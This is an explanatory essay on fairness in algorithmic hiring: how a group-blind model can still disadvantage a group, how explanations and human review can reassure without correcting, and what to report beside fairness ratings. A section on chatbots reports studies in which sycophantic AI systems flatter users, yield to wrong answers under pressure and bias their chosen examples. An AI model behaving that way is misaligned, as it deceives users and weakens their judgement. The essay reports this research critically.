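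People can therefore recognise blatant discrimination when somebody tells them about it, but real applicants seldom get that information. Participants who read a description of equal treatment also rated the system as fairer and supported it more than those who read nothing about groups, although nobody could check the description. An employer with discriminatory software could publish the same one.

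### How a blind algorithm can disadvantage a group

Applicants tend to prefer algorithms that ignore demographics, but a vendor can truthfully advertise that its algorithm does so even if it still disadvantages a group. Suppose software learns from the records of 200 earlier applicants and considers only whether each had a gap in employment. Many people in group B took time off to care for relatives, which did not affect how well they worked.

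| Group | Employment gap | Applicants | Suited to the job | Share suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| A | Yes | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| B | No | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| B | Yes | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The software cannot see the groups, so it combines them. Among everyone without a gap, 84 of 140 were suited to the job (60%). Among everyone with a gap, 28 of 60 were (47%). If it shortlists only people whose predicted chance of being suited is at least 50%, it will reject everyone with a gap. Applied to a similar set of applicants, this rule would select

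48 / 52 ≈ 92% of the suitable people in group A

36 / 60 = 60% of the suitable people in group B.

The software never used the group label, and it gives identical CVs identical scores. It still fails the equal opportunity rule by 32 percentage points, because employment gaps are more common in group B and the software interprets them incorrectly for that group.

In this example, if the software had the group label, it would learn that a gap means little in group B and shortlist all 60 suitable people. But it would also treat two applicants with the same CV differently because of their group, which many people would consider unfair and discrimination law may forbid.

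Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, conclude from earlier research that blindness to sensitive information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results. They also describe studies in which some people became more willing to allow this information after learning that a blind system could leave marginalised groups worse off, or that including the information would equalise error rates. The preference for blindness may therefore rest partly on a mistaken belief about what it achieves.

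### Explanations that reassure without informing

An explanation of the software in this example could make matters worse even if it were true. "We rejected you because of a gap in your employment" sounds relevant to the job, and a rejected applicant cannot see how the rule affects other people.

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how such explanations affect users. They paid 600 people a small bonus for each correct guess about whether a short online biography belonged to a professor or a teacher. Two groups saw an AI's recommendation with the words that had influenced it highlighted. One group saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other saw words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". A third group saw no highlighting. The researchers had trained two models but chose 14 biographies on which both gave the same recommendations. Eight recommendations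 were right, and all six mistakes fitted a stereotype, with female professors labelled as teachers and male teachers as professors.

| | Relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Accuracy of participants' decisions | 57% | 58% |

The highlighted words changed perceived fairness by about 1.1 standard deviations, although the advice was identical. Participants had some reason to judge fairness differently, since guessing a person's job from the word "she" is a poor procedure whatever the result. The questionnaire also explains part of the gap, because one of its three questions was whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words.

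Perceived fairness was also linked to overrides. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest, a difference of about five percentage points for each of the scale's four steps. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a similar figure from random assignment, where the gendered words lowered perceived fairness by one step and raised overrides by 4.5 percentage points. This similarity is consistent with perceived fairness affecting reliance, although the words could have influenced overrides directly. Participants also rated fairness after finishing the task, so those who had often disagreed with the AI may have called it unfair for that reason.

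The extra overrides did not make decisions more accurate. People who distrusted the AI rejected more of both its good and its bad advice, in about the same proportion. Neither kind of explanation raised accuracy above the 59% that participants reached without one.

But the explanations did change who was affected by the mistakes. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19 percentage points to about 10, partly because participants wrongly labelled more men as teachers. Highlighting relevant words, which made the AI seem fairer, widened the gap.

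*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect a model's direct use of a protected characteristic, but not its use of an input correlated with one. Telling people about the correlation helped. In the hiring example, this would mean an employer disclosing that employment gaps are twice as common in group B.

A dishonest operator can also use explanations to hide a model's use of sensitive information, a practice known as "fairwashing". Schoeffer and colleagues describe techniques for doing this. They also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the AI produced levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. Applicants who are given a reason therefore need some assurance that it is the real one.

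### Human checks that correct too little

A human reviewer can create the same false confidence. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict American students' ranks in a mathematics test, a task Dietvorst and colleagues had also used. Participants chose whether to get estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to submit the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

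Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average, although the loss was not significant when the estimate came from the algorithm. Participants were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to change them less when they did. They received no feedback to learn from. Sele and Chugunova did not measure perceived fairness, but their experiment shows how a safeguard can make people more willing to use a system without improving its decisions.

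Reviewers may do better if they form an opinion before seeing an algorithm's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI. Incorrect advice swayed them, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. A recruiter who sees a low score before reading the application may be a much weaker check than applicants imagine.

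### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots are a different example of a system that may not deserve its users' trust. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the second, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

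People whose chatbot told them they were justified rated its integrity and other moral qualities 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some called this chatbot "objective" or "fair", although it had taken their side before they typed anything.

Participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the critical chatbot as after talking to the flattering one. Flattery therefore raised trust without detectably changing how often people called the chatbot fair, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that perceived fairness produced the undeserved trust. Pleasure at a favourable verdict is a simpler explanation. The experiment also had no neutral adviser for comparison, because the critical chatbot was instructed to condemn whatever the user had done and so was biased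 too.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an unmodified chatbot with a version that put accuracy first and two that were more agreeable, in experiments with 200 people discussing policy and 198 writing emails. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version stayed right 82% of the time, the unmodified one 60% and the most agreeable one 9%.

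People nevertheless trusted the accurate version less than the unmodified one, and found it less respectful than any of the others. They trusted the agreeable versions no more than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference. Participants also never saw the test results, and questions about a four-day working week gave them few chances to notice a chatbot making an error.

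Users can miss a chatbot's bias when everything it tells them is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the user's current guess. People who received random examples of the true rule discovered it nearly five times as often. Users who checked each of the chatbot's examples would have found nothing wrong, because the bias was in which examples it chose.

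### The limits of a reassuring procedure

A good procedure can improve people's opinion of a bad decision only up to a point. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys in which American crowd workers read short descriptions of algorithmic decisions about hiring, insurance claims, advertisements, music and online videos. Participants rated their agreement that each decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to 100. Legitimacy is broader than procedural fairness, but the descriptions varied several safeguards relevant to both.

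The baseline safeguard was a notice that a computer had made the decision. Audits, impact assessments and human oversight did little more for ratings than this notice, and in some surveys they lowered them. An appeal raised ratings after a bad outcome, from an average of −4.07 when participants read only about the decision and its outcome to 17.89 when they also read about an appeal. These figures come from separate surveys of different people, so the real benefit may be smaller. In the survey that varied outcomes and safeguards together, an appeal scored 8.33 points higher than a notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes.

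An appeal did little to improve ratings of decisions based partly on race. In the surveys that left out outcomes, the ratings averaged −34.09 without an appeal and −31.94 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings stayed far below zero even when the outcome was good. This is reassuring, because an employer probably cannot use an appeal to make people accept open racial discrimination. But participants knew that race had played a part. If they had read only about employment gaps, they would have had nothing to object to. The descriptions also left out how the algorithm used race, so people might equally condemn software that used a group label to correct an error, as in the hiring example.

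Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting which inputs algorithms may use, instead of relying on procedural safeguards. Such limits would prevent some discrimination that no applicant could detect. But a ban on using race would not by itself prevent the use of inputs correlated with race, and it could block corrections that use race.

Appeals and explanations still have value. An appeal that reverses a wrongful rejection helps the applicant even if it changes nobody's opinion of the employer. People are also arguably entitled to a hearing when a decision affects their livelihood, just as a defendant is entitled to one even if the verdict would have been the same without it. When a fair system seems unfair, an honest explanation corrects that impression.

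Explanations can also expose real faults. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that describing what would have changed a decision was the best way to reveal a feature's unequal effect on different groups, but only to people who already thought using that feature was unfair. The gendered words in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment also revealed something true about one of the models.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions in three ways, in varying order: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People's decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw the charts than when they decided alone. The charts brought only a marginal improvement over recommendations without them, perhaps because the researchers had balanced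 the recommendations across groups. The bias figures were randomly generated, so participants could not have learned anything true about the AI from them. The charts may have reminded people to be careful, which is useful but different from helping them identify a biased system.

### What to report beside a fairness rating

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a fair system must pass both an audit of its formal properties and an assessment by the people it judges. A company that publishes just the assessment has shown only that people like its system. A useful report would present that assessment alongside evidence that could contradict it.

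| What to report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| What raters knew about the system, and whether it was true | Whether they were judging the procedure or an advertisement |
| The share of suitable people rejected and unsuitable people accepted in each group, with the number of cases | Harm that no single applicant can see |
| Which formal rule the operator chose, and why | Whether people reject the system or only the rule |
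| Ratings from each affected group, before and after the result | Disagreements that an average hides, and the effect of winning or losing |
| How many people appealed and how many succeeded | Whether the appeal corrects mistakes or only reassures |
| How often human reviewers fixed an error and how often they introduced one | Whether the human check works |

Researchers should also test whether the rating can detect unfairness at all. They could show one group of people the real system and another group a deliberately biased version, with the information that applicants would normally get:

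sensitivity = average rating of the fairer version − average rating of the biased version

If the fairer version of a system scores 5.1 out of 7 and the biased one 5.0, a rating of 5 is almost no help in telling which one an applicant faces. Wang, Harper and Zhu found a difference of 0.40 points, but their participants had seen a table of error rates for each group. Rejected applicants almost never see such a table, so in an ordinary applicant survey the ratings of fairer and biased systems probably differ by less.

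The same comparison could show how to respond when a system passes its audit but people still consider it unfair. The operator could give half of them the audit results in plain language. If their fairness ratings rise, the low ratings probably came from a lack of information. If their ratings stay low, people may object to the rule the operator chose or to being judged by software at all, and a better explanation is unlikely to change their minds.
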